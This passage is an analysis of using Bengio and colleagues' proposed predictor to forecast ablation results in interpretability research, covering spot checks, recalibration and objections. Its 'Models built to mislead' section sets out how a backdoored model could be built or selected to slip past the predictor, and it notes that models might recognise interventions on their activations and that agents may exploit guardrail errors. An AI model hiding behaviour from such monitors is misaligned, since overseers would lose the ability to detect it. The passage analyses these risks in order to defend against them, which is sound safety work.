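Spot checks also have to be random, and researchers should draw the sample only after recording the predictor's forecasts. If they run only the flagged ablations, they learn how many flags are false alarms but nothing about the ablations that should have been flagged and weren't. The next training set then has the same gap. Reserving a fixed share of runs, perhaps 5%, for unflagged ablations would prevent this. These runs are useful because they help researchers judge hundreds of other forecasts, even though most would score low on the usual measure, since each has little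 chance of changing a decision about its own head.

Bengio and colleagues' rule against selecting predictors for their consequences forbids choosing between versions by their errors after deployment, so a laboratory couldn't choose the version with the better record on new experiments. The rule is relevant even to ablations, because although a forecast can't change a fixed network's output, it can change which ablations people run. If only those count towards the score, selection will favour predictors whose forecasts lead people towards easy experiments. Scoring the predictors on a random sample that doesn't depend on their forecasts would remove most of this incentive, but it would still break the rule as written. Testing them on a held-back part of the original dataset would follow the rule.

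### Starting again with each new network

A catch rate of 80% on one network doesn't guarantee 80% on the next. According to Bengio and colleagues, forecasts about the future depend on the causes behind past data continuing to operate. The arithmetic of neural networks doesn't change, but every new target has new weights, and a developer may have trained it in a way that makes old patterns misleading. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions, and compare this to an established theory failing when experiments reach untested conditions. A new kind of network could well present such conditions.

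Some recalibration takes little work. A few dozen measured effects can show whether the forecasts are generally too large or too small, and researchers can include these results in the predictor's context for each new question without retraining it. The 2026 paper's rules allow this, since they keep new results out of the current training run but let the predictor use them as information. In experiments on language-model training, providing records of this kind improved forecasts more than using a stronger model did.

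The catch rate is much harder to measure because it depends only on the ablations that matter, which are rare. Estimating a rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points takes around 60 of them. If 2% of ablations matter, researchers would have to run about 3,000 at random to find 60. That is three times as many as the whole list in the example, so for a single new network it would be easier to run everything on the list.

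A team could plant effects by fine-tuning 60 copies of the network, each with a different hidden behaviour, and count how many the predictor catches. This gives a usable success rate, but only for behaviours the team thought of. Pooling results from many similar networks would avoid that problem, but the pooled rate may not apply to a network that differs from the rest.

### Models built to mislead

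So far, the predictor's errors have been accidental, but someone who builds a model to hide something can choose where the predictor fails. A predictor that is given only a model's description and its answers to ordinary prompts can't distinguish two models that differ only in how they respond to one trigger. A builder who knows what the predictor is given can therefore choose a trigger that doesn't appear there.

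A builder who can query the predictor can also keep trying new versions of a model until one passes. Suppose the predictor catches 80% of models with a trigger. If each new version has an independent 20% chance of passing, the builder needs five attempts on average and has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten. The catch rate measured on ordinary models is therefore almost no guide to whether the predictor will catch a model that someone selected for passing. Bengio describes the same danger for AI agents in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. A clever agent may find actions that a guardrail wrongly approves, because neural networks always make some mistakes.

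He answers that a Scientist AI would also estimate how reliable its own probability is, and could decline to answer when that estimate is low. This should help with inputs that look strange, but it would help less with a model that looks ordinary, which is what the builder is aiming for. Simpler precautions may help more. Researchers can keep the builder from querying the predictor, give the predictor the weights as well as a description, and choose spot checks that the builder can't anticipate.

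Separating facts from claims helps in alignment research because the predictor treats a developer's statement that a model has no hidden behaviour only as a claim. But the model's own outputs count as facts, since they are results of executed computations. If a model behaves well on every recorded prompt, its outputs can therefore mislead the predictor even though every entry in the dataset is true.

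The ablation itself might also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which language models recognised dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations. Dropout sets random parts of an activation to zero, which is similar to an ablation. A model that could recognise an intervention could in principle respond to it differently, although recognising one is a long way from concealing a behaviour. If a model did respond differently, the result of the ablation would give the wrong impression of it, and so would a perfect forecast of that result.

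### Objections to the plan

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can gather information even if its predictor only supplies probabilities, as long as people or audited code do the acting. They are replying to critics who doubt that a system can do good science without acting, because good scientists choose what to look at next and a passive predictor would fall behind one that explores. The reply works especially well for interpretability, where a rule such as "run every ablation with a forecast above 10%, plus a random 5% of the rest" can choose experiments without an agent. A stronger objection is that nobody can learn causes from passive data, since two things can go together without either causing the other. But ablation data isn't passive, because every ablation is an intervention, and the predictor can learn from the results regardless of who ran it.

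The reply is weaker for research that can't be reduced to a list. Someone has to invent the 1,000 candidates, notice odd results and think of new kinds of experiments. The proposed experiment generator might do part of this, but its designers warn that such a system could try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding tampering from the experiments it may consider.

Another criticism is that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. Anyone can ask it how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio doesn't dispute this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He plans to build an agent in roughly this way, and thinks it can keep the predictor's guarantees because the same system would estimate both whether an action achieves the goal and whether it is safe. He may be right, but then the plan's safety can't depend on the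 predictor having no goals. A laboratory that used the predictor only to rank ablations would avoid most of the problem, because a bad choice would at worst waste an experimental run.

The most basic objection is that the predictor doesn't exist yet. The 2026 paper specifies what the system for separating facts from claims must achieve, but not how to build it. Its claims about accuracy rest partly on assumptions that it supports only informally. It also proposes training the predictor from scratch, to avoid the human-like drives that a language model may have picked up from its training text. The experiment forecasts whose accuracy has been measured come from such language models, so that accuracy may not carry over to the new predictor.

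Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective and data, and using the results as evidence about the approach. Ablations would suit that test well because researchers could score thousands of forecasts against exact results and see whether the fine-tuned model is overconfident less often than the original, particularly on networks unlike any in its training data.
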